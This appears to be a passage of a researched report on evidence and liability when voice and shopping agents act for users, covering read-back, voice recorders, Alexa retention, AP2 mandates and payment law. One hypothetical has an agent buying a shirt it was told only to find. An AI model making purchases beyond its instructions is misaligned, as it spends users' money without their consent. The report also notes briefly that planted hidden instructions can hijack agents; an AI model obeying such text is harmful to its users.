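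The signature can't replace read-back because it may come long after the patient has taken the drug. It may also come from a colleague who never heard the order, and who can judge whether the entry makes medical sense but not whether the first doctor said it. If the nurse misheard one reasonable dose as another, the colleague might sign without noticing the error. An approval from Dana's spouse the next day would have a similar weakness, since it could show that the household accepted the flight but not that Dana had asked for it.

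Laboratories also phone urgent test results to wards, and a wrong name or number could lead to the wrong treatment. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, took their model for these calls from aviation. That year the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made read-back of critical results part of its safety goals, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*.

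Later reports show that hospitals didn't always follow the procedure. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes cases in which the person who took the call didn't verify the patient and the result by reading them back. But read-back can help only if someone makes the call and reaches the right person. In most of the cases the Advisory discusses, staff had to discover critical results for themselves after the laboratory never reported them. In others, the laboratory called the wrong doctor or number, or the doctor was slow to respond.

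### When a confirmation is worth the time

Confirmations take time, and people who hear too many of them may agree out of habit. Pilots on a busy radio frequency already compete for a chance to speak. Each aircraft in the 2006 study needed about 13 messages and 76 seconds of airtime. Cardosi accepted that a bare "roger" is often necessary when the frequency is crowded, even though it gives the controller nothing to check.

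The missed corrections suggest that attention is also limited. Cardosi warned that a controller may already be thinking about the next message while a pilot is reading back the last one. Someone ordering groceries while cooking will probably listen less carefully than a controller, who is trained to listen for errors and knows that lives depend on it.

A user who says yes out of habit can end up worse off than one who was never asked to confirm. If Dana says yes without listening, the agent still books the wrong flight, and the company now has a recording of her accepting it. The recording would be accurate, but someone who heard it would greatly overestimate how much she had considered the terms.

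Long confirmations are also hard to take in. Prinzo and her co-authors found errors in 3.8 per cent of read-backs when the controller's message covered one topic, such as speed, and in 25.7 per cent when it covered four. *ATCion* (2026), a study of visual aids for pilots, found a similar pattern. Average read-back accuracy in its three test conditions ranged from 85 to 90 per cent for messages of up to four terms, and from 49 to 79 per cent for longer ones. Drivers don't usually have to repeat what an agent tells them, but they do have to remember the start of a confirmation until it ends. If an agent also read out the baggage rules, seat number and loyalty points, Dana might be less likely to notice the word "Maine".

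One answer is to confirm only actions with serious consequences. Suppose one booking in 100 is wrong, a wrong booking costs $300 to fix, and a confirmation catches two thirds of the errors. Asking then saves an average of $2 per booking, which is probably worth ten seconds of Dana's time. At the same rates, asking about a $4 coffee saves less than three cents. Both savings disappear if frequent questions make people stop listening, which is a reason not to ask about the coffee.

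The amount of information in an instruction is a poor guide to its consequences. Pilots in Cardosi's study read back about 75 per cent of messages with five pieces of information but only 8 per cent of those with one, such as "Cleared for take-off".

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) proposes grading language errors in air traffic control by what they could cause. If the controller says "four thousand" and the pilot answers "five thousand", the error is critical because the aircraft could come into conflict with other traffic. An "ehm" before a correct answer is harmless, and so is "two-fifty" for a speed of 250 knots. A system that only compared words might flag all three, and controllers would soon learn to ignore it. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* cites software that detected 81 per cent of read-back errors in real recordings from airspace managed by Isavia, Iceland's air navigation company.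 Automatic checks may therefore be useful even though they miss some errors.

A voice agent may also misjudge the consequences for the same reason that it misunderstood the instruction. If it misinterpreted Dana's request as one for an earlier flight to the same city, it might classify the change as minor and not ask for confirmation. It would be safer for ordinary software to inspect the finished request and require confirmation if, say, the destination had changed or the total exceeded a limit. Dana's booking would have failed both tests, even if the language model had classified the change as minor.

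### Recordings that erase themselves

Read-back reduces errors at the time, but when something still goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what people said. Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder for this purpose. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that the device starts when the aircraft powers up. It records radio calls, the pilots' conversation and sounds such as warnings and engine noise. When its memory is full, it records over the oldest audio. The first recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and until recently American rules required only two hours.

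This design works well after a crash, because the loss of power stops the recorder and preserves the audio. It works less well when the aircraft lands safely, because the recorder keeps recording over old audio until someone turns it off. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet before flying over two waiting aircraft. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had recorded over the crew's conversation.

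Alaska Airlines flight 1282 also lost its cockpit voice recording. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off the Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US air accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said nobody had pulled the circuit breaker to stop the recorder and the audio had been "completely overwritten", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

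A second record was missing too. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory without creating the required removal record, and that somebody had closed it without four bolts. None of the staff said they knew who had opened it. A longer retention period could have preserved the recording the airline lost, but it would not have helped with the removal record, because Boeing never made one.

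The NTSB had asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations that overwritten audio had hampered. Congress required the longer recorders in May 2024. The FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives the current dates. Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must have the longer recorders. The rule will apply to various other new aircraft in 2027 or 2029, depending mainly on their weight, and existing airliners have until 16 May 2030. Until then, some airliners can still lose a recording as flight 1282 did.

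The delay is partly due to the cost of changing equipment already in use. The FAA estimated that a new 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorders in about 23,000 existing aircraft, at $25,000 each, would cost roughly $582 million.

A voice agent could keep a similar rolling recording, but 25 hours would often be too short. If Dana booked on Monday and noticed the wrong city on Wednesday, the audio would be gone. The right period depends on how long people take to discover a mistake. Saving the audio also shouldn't depend on somebody remembering to do it. The NTSB wants airlines to have effective procedures for preserving recordings, but an agent's software could save the audio automatically whenever a user complained, cancelled a booking or asked for a refund.

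Pilots and their unions objected that longer recordings would capture conversations from earlier flights unrelated to an accident. They feared leaks and punishment, and some argued that crews worried about being overheard would speak less openly, which could cause accidents. The FAA decided the value to investigators outweighed these concerns. Its rules forbid it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences.

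That protection has a large gap, because the FAA returns the recorder to its owner after an investigation and says it has no authority over what airlines do with the audio they hold. A comparable rule for voice agents would have to bind the company that holds the recordings, which could otherwise save the audio for a dispute and then use it for advertising.

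## Amazon's Alexa and the limits on keeping voice recordings

Unlike pilots, who know that the cockpit has a recorder, some of the people Alexa records at home are children or guests who never chose to use it. Brokers have a duty to record orders, but Amazon doesn't, so it can let customers decide how long it keeps the recordings. A customer who deletes her recordings gains some privacy but may lose the only proof of what she asked for.

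### What Alexa keeps

An Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" and then sends sound to Amazon's cloud, including a fraction of a second from before the word. According to *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, Amazon also makes a transcript to help Alexa interpret the request. Customers can play the recordings, read the transcripts and see Alexa's replies in Review Alexa History. Amazon suggests in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* that customers use this feature to find out what went wrong after a mistake. For example, a customer could hear herself say "Portland" and check whether Alexa had answered "Portland, Maine".

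The customer's settings, and the way she talks to Alexa, determine how long this material lasts.

| Setting or method | Recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after 3 or 18 months | Lasts that long after the last request in the chat | Lasts as long as the recording |
| "Don't save recordings" | Amazon deletes it after processing the request | Lasts 30 days after the last interaction in the chat |
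| Voice request in the Amazon Shopping app | Amazon deletes it automatically | Lasts until the customer deletes it |
| Microphone on Alexa.com | Amazon deletes it after transcribing it | The customer can check it before sending, and it then counts as a typed request |

Customers can also delete recordings and transcripts by hand. Amazon may still keep other records, including the actions Alexa took and the products the customer searched for. Outside companies that offer services through Alexa can receive transcripts but not recordings, and deleting a transcript at Amazon does not delete their copies.

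Deletion can therefore remove Dana's words and leave only an entry for a flight to PWM. Reporting the problem to Alexa would help only partly, because Amazon says it then keeps the transcripts and related information but does not mention the audio.

Alexa+ customers may also have more stray conversation in their history, because joining turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people keep talking to Alexa without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request.

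### Buying by voice

Customers complete three times as many purchases with Alexa+ as with the original Alexa, according to Amazon figures reported by Modern Retail (2026). Alexa allows voice purchases by default and charges them to the customer's usual payment method. Customers can turn this off or, as Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains, set a four-digit code that they must say to confirm an order. The code protects reasonably well against orders from a television or a small child, but less well against Dana's passenger, who would hear it the first time she used it. It also wouldn't have prevented the wrong booking, since Dana would have given the code believing she was going to Oregon.

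Customers can instead limit purchases to voices that Alexa recognises. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this control does not cover digital goods such as Kindle books or payments through Amazon Pay. The purchasing settings may not apply at all when a customer has given her card details directly to an outside company.

If a customer chooses "Don't save recordings", the most private setting, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on her account, so she can no longer restrict purchases to familiar voices. To keep that restriction, she has to let Amazon save some of her speech.

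Even with good evidence, a customer may recover little from Amazon. The *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) warns that Alexa may take "an action different from what you requested" and caps the company's liability at $50 unless the law requires otherwise. Dana's change fee alone was $140. Amazon refunds accidental purchases of digital content if the customer asks within seven days, but services bought from other companies fall under those companies' policies.

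### The end of local processing

Until March 2025, owners of some Echo devices could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process the audio itself. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March as it added generative AI to Alexa. The company said the new features needed its cloud's processing power, according to an email quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Amazon switched customers who took no action to "Don't save recordings".

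The two settings sound alike, but the new one requires more trust. Amazon never received the audio under the old setting, whereas it now receives the audio and promises to delete it. Customers can't check that it has.

### The 2023 case over children's recordings

American regulators had already accused Amazon of breaking such a promise. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Alexa by default kept recordings and transcripts forever, even for people who had stopped using it. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Federal law on children's online privacy forbids companies to keep a child's personal information longer than they reasonably need it.

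The complaint also alleged that until mid-2019 Amazon kept the transcripts when customers deleted the recordings. The text and the play button both disappeared from the customer's screen, so a parent would have thought that the transcript and the recording were gone. For about a year, 30,000 employees could access customers' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business reason to.

Amazon said it kept children's voice recordings to answer their requests, let parents review the recordings, and improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that the other two purposes don't require keeping the audio forever. This argument is persuasive when a child asks for a joke, but would be less so when an adult buys something, because somebody may need the recording weeks later. Amazon did not, however, give proving purchases as a reason for keeping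 the children's recordings.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In its response, Amazon pointed out that it requires parental consent and lets parents decide how long to keep recordings, or whether to keep them at all. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) imposed a $25 million penalty. Amazon must:

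- identify child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's information within 90 days, unless a parent objects or the child returns
- delete voice recordings and full transcripts when a customer asks
- stop using deleted information to create or improve its products, though it may keep models that it had already trained
- describe truthfully what it keeps and who has access.

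The order set no maximum period for keeping adults' recordings, and its 20-year privacy programme covers only location data. It required Amazon to keep records of deletion requests and its responses for five years. An auditor can use these records, without the recording, to check whether the company acted on a request.

### People who never accepted the terms

Under Amazon's current terms, the account holder agrees on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa through the account. It is unclear how far one person can agree for the rest of a household. Hayley Tice sued Amazon over recordings made by a device her husband had bought. *Ninth Circuit Sends Alexa Surreptitious Recording Case to Arbitration*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that she had accepted Amazon's general terms but said she had never accepted Alexa's.

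The trial court divided Tice's complaint into three situations: she had spoken to Alexa deliberately, Alexa had picked up her voice in the background while someone else used it, or it had recorded when nobody had activated it. Because her husband had agreed to arbitration, the court sent the first two situations to an arbitrator, but not the third. In *Hayley Tice v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an arbitrator should also decide whether the agreement covered the third. Judge Eaton dissented. He thought it unfair to bind Tice to "limitless terms" just because she was married to the person who accepted them.

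The decision concerned who would hear the case, not whether Amazon could lawfully record her, and it is not a binding precedent. The same three judges let a group of children keep their case in court. *Amazon Can’t Force Arbitration of Minors’ Privacy Lawsuit Over Alexa Recordings* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the children had not signed Alexa's terms, although their parents would have had to arbitrate. Neither ruling supports treating Dana's consent as her passenger's consent.

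In a later case, Judge Robert Lasnik held on 31 March 2026 that Amazon does not break the federal wiretap law when household members talk to Alexa on purpose, because Amazon is then a party to the conversation. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) reports that he let claims continue over "false wakes", in which the device mistakes another sound for its wake word. According to Courthouse News, claims under Florida and Maryland law also survived, but he dismissed those under Washington's consumer protection statute.

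MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that bystanders in that case, who had not registered a device, could not sue for damages as a class because they had no method for counting the unauthorised recordings of each person. Counting them would presumably require identifying the voices, which would further intrude on their privacy.

### AI companies on the line

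California's rule that everyone must consent to a recording now affects AI services. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes new lawsuits about who counts as part of the conversation when a company hires an AI service.

In one, a woman says she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent run by SoundHound, which transcribed the call and collected her card details. She had heard that the call would be recorded, but argues that this did not tell her a separate AI company would receive it and use it to improve its own models. Her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy to show that the company was acting for itself and not just for the restaurant.

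Another suit concerns Granola, which transcribes meetings from a participant's computer without a visible bot. That participant's consent would normally satisfy federal law, but not if the recording is made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff says Granola's alleged violations of California law meet that exception. A third suit, over Google's Gemini, failed in July 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint.

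These are allegations, and the courts may reject them. Still, a company that keeps a call only to prove what was ordered can better argue that it is the restaurant's tool than a company that also trains its models on the call. An announcement that a call "will be recorded" may not cover both uses.

### Voiceprints

A company that identifies speakers may also have to comply with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers voiceprints, measurements that can identify a person by voice. Levine (2025) explains in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* that before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell people in writing why it is collecting it and how long it will keep it, and must get a written release. The statute provides for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

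In November 2025 a federal judge allowed Illinois residents to sue Amazon as a class over Alexa's voice IDs. Amazon denies breaking the law. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) puts the class at 1.2 million people, so an award of $1,000 each would come to $1.2 billion. The parties had a second mediation scheduled for 29 October 2026. Similar suits followed against Walmart in August (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*) and against Zoom in September (Richards, 2026, *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*).

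Dana could give a written release when she set up her agent, but her passenger could not easily do so during a drive. The software may have to measure the passenger's voice too, to establish that the passenger is not Dana. A PIN avoids this problem but provides weaker evidence about who used it.

### Purpose and storage limits in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to specify why it collects personal data. The company may not use the data for incompatible purposes, or keep it in identifiable form for longer than its purposes require. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these rules to voice assistants in its *Guidelines 02/2021*. It treated carrying out requests, improving the speech models, identifying users by voice and personalising advertising as separate purposes, each of which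 needs a legal basis.

The Board also said that keeping data until the user asks for its deletion does not comply with the storage limit. According to the FTC, Alexa did this by default in the United States in 2023.

Proving a purchase could be a legitimate purpose for keeping a recording, with a retention period based on how long the customer has to complain. That purpose would hardly justify keeping a request to play jazz. The GDPR also lets people ask a company to hold data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. If Dana lived in France, she could use this right to prevent a routine deletion, provided she asked in time.

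### When a court stops the deletion

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this overrode its promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Another judge upheld the order in June.

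OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. The order did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" contracts, because OpenAI stored no logs for them. A court could make a similar order about voice recordings, so a company can't honestly promise that it will always delete them on schedule.

The power to stop deletion can also help users. Under American federal rules, a court can act against a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept once it could foresee a lawsuit. The party must have meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before the court may tell a jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. Dana should therefore complain in writing and ask the company to save the recording, so that the company can't easily say later that it hadn't expected a dispute.

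### Weighing proof against privacy

Dana would suffer most from a missing recording because she is the likely claimant. The company may still have its action log, and a court might reasonably assume that the agent did what she asked. If she could obtain a recording, she could challenge that assumption.

But most recordings will never help settle a dispute. If a household makes 20 requests a day and two purchases a month, Alexa receives about 7,300 requests a year, of which 24 involve a purchase. Keeping the other 7,276 exposes the family to curious employees, hackers and other people's lawsuits. It also exposes visitors, who gain nothing from a record of the family's shopping. The case for long retention is strong only for requests with consequences, such as purchases.

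Software can't always identify in advance which recordings will matter. If Dana tells the agent to cancel a hotel and the agent does nothing, there may be no action to mark the recording as important. The American rule on trading calls has the same gap when a broker ignores an order. Keeping every recording for a few weeks would give people time to notice such failures, and the company could then delete those that had not led to a purchase or a complaint.

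### Ways to keep less sound

A company could keep only the clip in which the user authorised the action. This would preserve Dana's sentence and her passenger's "yeah, do it", enough to show that neither of them mentioned Maine. But it could omit a $400 limit from earlier in the drive, or a correction made just after the clip ended. The company would also be choosing which evidence to keep. A safer clip would include the agent's questions, the seconds after it committed to the booking, and any earlier instructions that the booking relied on.

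The recording could be stored on Dana's phone instead of the company's servers. Employees could not browse it, and one break-in at the company would not expose everybody's conversations. Her speech might still have to pass through the company's cloud for processing, so local storage would not restore the local processing that Echo owners lost in 2025. Dana could also delete a recording that hurt her case, and the company could accuse her of editing any recording she used as evidence.

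A digital fingerprint, or hash, can be used to check the accusation of editing. Software calculates a short code from the recording, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 32-byte code however long the recording is, and nobody can turn the code back into speech. If the company stored the fingerprint at the time of the booking and sent Dana a copy, either side could later show that her file was unchanged.

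A match would not show who was speaking, whether the file contained the whole conversation, or whether somebody had faked the recording before the software calculated the fingerprint. Dana would need to keep the original file, since converting it to another audio format would change the fingerprint. If she lost her phone and had no backup, nobody could work out what she had said from the company's 32-byte fingerprint. Fingerprints of transcripts are less private than fingerprints of recordings, because someone could calculate them for "yes, book it" and other likely phrases and look for a match.

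## Signed payment mandates for shopping agents

A fingerprint can show that nobody has edited Dana's recording, but not that she approved the purchase. A digital signature can provide some evidence of her approval. To sign a text, software uses a secret key to calculate a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code came from the secret key and that the text hasn't changed. In agent payments, the signed text is a mandate, which states what the user has allowed the agent to buy.

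In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system of mandates. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

Agents still buy very little. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) reports that Uber told investors other companies' AI agents ordered four rides and about 500 meals in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million orders. The rules for settling disputes about such purchases have therefore had little testing.

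### Open and closed mandates

The first version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the current version, which has two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. The bank doesn't see the shopping list, but an investigator can later match the two mandates because they share a fingerprint of the order.

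Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, while a closed one covers a single finished order.

| Mandate | Contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items and merchants | The user, or the AI provider on her behalf |
| Open payment | Limits such as a maximum amount, permitted payees and cards | The user, or the AI provider on her behalf |
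| Closed checkout | The exact order, already signed by the merchant | The user or AI provider if she is present, the agent if she is absent |
| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and card | The user or AI provider if she is present, the agent if she is absent |

When the user is present, the agent assembles an order, the merchant signs it, and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, a browser or part of the agent's own app. The trusted surface shows the user the order, checks her identity, for example with a fingerprint reader, and creates the signed mandates. It must be conventional software with no language model. AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting hidden instructions for an agent to obey.

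When the user will be absent, she approves open mandates in advance. These include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. Once the agent has found a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order is within the limits. A merchant that is unsure can ask the user to come back and approve the final order.

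### Turning Dana's words into limits

Suppose Dana makes the same request, with its $400 limit, and leaves the agent to carry it out while she drives. The agent's language model has to turn her words into open mandates, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the method "outside of the scope". The agent must repeat back what it thinks she wants to buy, and she must approve this and confirm her identity before the agent goes ahead.

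The price cap is the easiest part. The agent would set AP2's amount limit to 40000, because the documentation specifies a whole number of cents, although one of its examples gives 100.50, so a developer might get this wrong. The limit applies to the whole payment, so the payment companies should refuse to pay $529. The limit would also have exposed the disagreement about the change fee. If the agent had interpreted Dana's $400 as covering only the fare, it would have needed a higher cap, and she could have objected when she saw "up to $540".

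AP2 has no built-in destination limit. The closest thing is a list of acceptable items, each with an identifier and a title, so the agent would have to find suitable flights and list them first. Dana might see "Portland, Maine, Thursday 7:05" or just "Flight 482 to Portland", depending on the title. The travel date also has to go in the item, because AP2's date limit restricts when the payment happens. Developers can define new kinds of limit, including a destination limit, but companies must refuse an order if they don't recognise one of its limits. A destination limit would therefore work only with airlines that had adopted it.

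Dana didn't mention an expiry time, so the agent has to choose one. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour.

### What a valid signature proves

Now suppose the agent lists only flights to Maine, and Dana approves the list without noticing. The agent finds one for $380 including all fees. The signature is valid, the flight is on the list and the price is under the cap, so every company accepts the order. They have checked that the purchase fits the limits and that Dana approved the limits, but not that the limits fit what she said.

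AP2's payment mandates can't be used to check an agent's actions against what the user said, because they have no entry for the user's words. According to the specification, mandates that pass all the tests can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties "saw". Massar writes in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that AP2 records the user's original words alongside the machine's interpretation, so that an adjudicator can see where the two diverged. The current mandates list no such entry, so he may have been describing an earlier version.

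Leaving the words out makes sense because an airline doesn't need to read Dana's conversation with her agent. A developer could instead add a fingerprint of the recording to the mandate. Dana could then show later which recording the limits came from, if somebody had kept the audio.

The signature is weaker evidence when the AI provider signs for the user, because the same company interprets Dana's words, shows her the result and signs a statement that she approved it. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, which protects against a rogue agent but not against a careless or dishonest provider. The FCC would not have let a phone company verify its own sales. A mandate signed with a key from Dana's bank or another outside issuer would be stronger evidence, although the agent would still have written the text.

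AP2 also lets others decide how long to keep mandates and how to retrieve them. To protect privacy, a mandate can replace details such as the acceptable flights with fingerprints, and the company then needs a separate file to show the original details. If it kept the mandate but lost that file, it could prove that Dana had signed the mandate but couldn't show what those details were.

### Signing without a screen

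AP2's documentation says the trusted surface displays the mandate to the user, but doesn't explain how someone would approve one by ear. Many blind people use phones with a screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen. They can approve a mandate as meaningfully as anyone else if the developer has labelled it properly. The documentation shows one sample purchase, a rabbit for $150, as a table with columns for the name, quantity, price and total. If the developer forgot to label the columns, a blind customer might hear only "one, 150, 150" after the word "rabbit".

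Approval is harder with a smart speaker, or for a driver who can't safely look at a screen. The trusted surface could read aloud a fixed sentence filled in with details from the mandate, such as "One flight to Portland, Maine, for up to $400 in total, on Thursday." The city and the total should come before the other details, and the user should be able to ask for a repeat.

Dana then needs a way to sign. A fingerprint check on her phone would identify her more reliably than a spoken "yes" or PIN, and she wouldn't have to read anything, though she might have to wait until she had parked. Someone who owns only a smart speaker may have no device that holds a key of their own, so the AI provider would have to sign for them, leaving them with the weaker kind of evidence.

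When users hear a mandate read aloud, their signature covers its text and not the audio, so the company should keep a recording of the spoken version, including any interruption.

### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

OpenAI has taken a more cautious approach. After shelving an earlier checkout service, it launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, according to *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026). Its agents can pay merchants, but the user has to approve each purchase, whereas AP2 also lets users approve limits in advance and have the agent buy while they are away.

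Dana would be better off with the Wallet, because a finished order is easier to judge than a set of limits. She would have had a chance to see the $529 before paying. Wagman thinks this safeguard won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval every time is merely "a faster checkout button". That objection is fair for some errands. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, which the agent couldn't follow if it needed approval and the user was asleep. The objection is less persuasive for flights, because most people book them so rarely that one more tap hardly matters.

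Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it and to verify and authenticate the user's instruction, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. The framework is meant to give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). These companies don't routinely exchange that information now.

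PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who asks for a vacation under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes to meet it. The open standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts before buying and makes the agent wait for a person to approve riskier choices. This could help with non-refundable tickets, which can meet a correct price cap but have conditions the buyer doesn't want.

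### What American law gives Dana

American payment law protects people best when a stranger uses their account. It is less helpful when their own agent buys the wrong thing.

If Dana paid by credit card, federal Regulation Z would limit her liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card networks' own rules generally reduce this to zero. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. Dana gave the agent her card so that it could buy flights, and the airline had no reason to doubt its authority. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares this to handing a credit card to someone who then buys the wrong item, a purchase the bank still regards as authorised.

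Regulation Z also lets customers dispute a charge for something they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. Dana could argue that she never agreed to Maine. The airline would reply that it had delivered what the order specified, and with AP2 it would have a signed mandate to prove it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with a related shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate's purpose as providing proof that "protects business".

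Dana would have less protection with a debit card. Regulation E limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, usually to $50 or $500 depending on how quickly she reports them. The limit doesn't apply if she gave her card or other means of access to someone who then exceeded their authority, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. Regulation E also has no equivalent of the credit card rule on goods that don't match the agreement.

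Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* notes that nobody knows whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this exception. The answer may not matter much. If the agent isn't a person, the bank can say that Dana made the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool. If the agent or the company behind it is a person, the bank can say that she gave that person access. Her best argument might be that the company never had her card or password, only a limited digital token that didn't permit this purchase.

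#### Correcting a mistake under UETA

Section 10 of UETA, the model state law on electronic transactions, may also let a buyer out of a contract. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 shirts from a website instead of ten. She can cancel if the website gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Once she learns of it, she must promptly tell the seller that she didn't intend to be bound, and follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received. She must not have used or benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms.

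The rule doesn't fit Dana's case well. It covers errors made by the individual, and she may not have made one, since "Portland" was the right name for the city she wanted. She also used her own agent to deal with the airline's system. A court might treat the agent's mistake as hers because the agent was her tool, but the text doesn't settle this.

She would be in a better position if the agent had belonged to the airline. Neely describes a British trial in which an AI agent ordered nine small pizzas from Papa Johns and paid directly from a bank account. The agent belonged to Papa Johns, so a customer who misspoke would have met section 10's requirement of dealing with the seller's software. An auditor should find out whose agent took the order, because identical conversations could have different legal results.

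The customer can also lose this right through a confirmation step. If a trusted surface showed Dana "Portland, Maine" and she approved it, she had an opportunity to correct the error, even if she wasn't paying attention. Sellers therefore have a good reason to include a confirmation step, and customers have a good reason to read what it shows before approving.

Section 10 also covers transmission errors when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting them. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. This might help Dana if the airline had agreed to check her mandate and then failed to do so. In other cases, the ordinary law of mistake and the contract's terms apply.

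### A record without a remedy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an August Fortune article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, calls AP2 "no help" in the rest of its title when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the AI provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

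AP2 would do better in this example than the title suggests. A retailer that required a mandate should refuse the order, because the user had signed nothing that allowed a purchase. A purchase could still go through if the retailer instead accepted an older, broader permission, like the standing authorisations for bank debits. Luitel gives the example of an access token that the user approved weeks earlier, which still works even though today's instruction was only to look.

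The criticism is stronger when the user signed a mandate that was wrong. AP2 then provides good evidence of the purchase but no right to a refund. Its documentation acknowledges this, describing the goal as supplying evidence that helps payment networks assign responsibility. That division of labour is sensible, but the networks haven't finished their part. Digital Transactions (2026) reported in May that the U.S. Payments Forum, which represents banks, merchants and card networks, still regarded responsibility for failed agent transactions as unsettled.

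Congress may not fill the gap soon. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also have a federal agency identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's request to the final outcome across different companies.

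### Who should bear the loss

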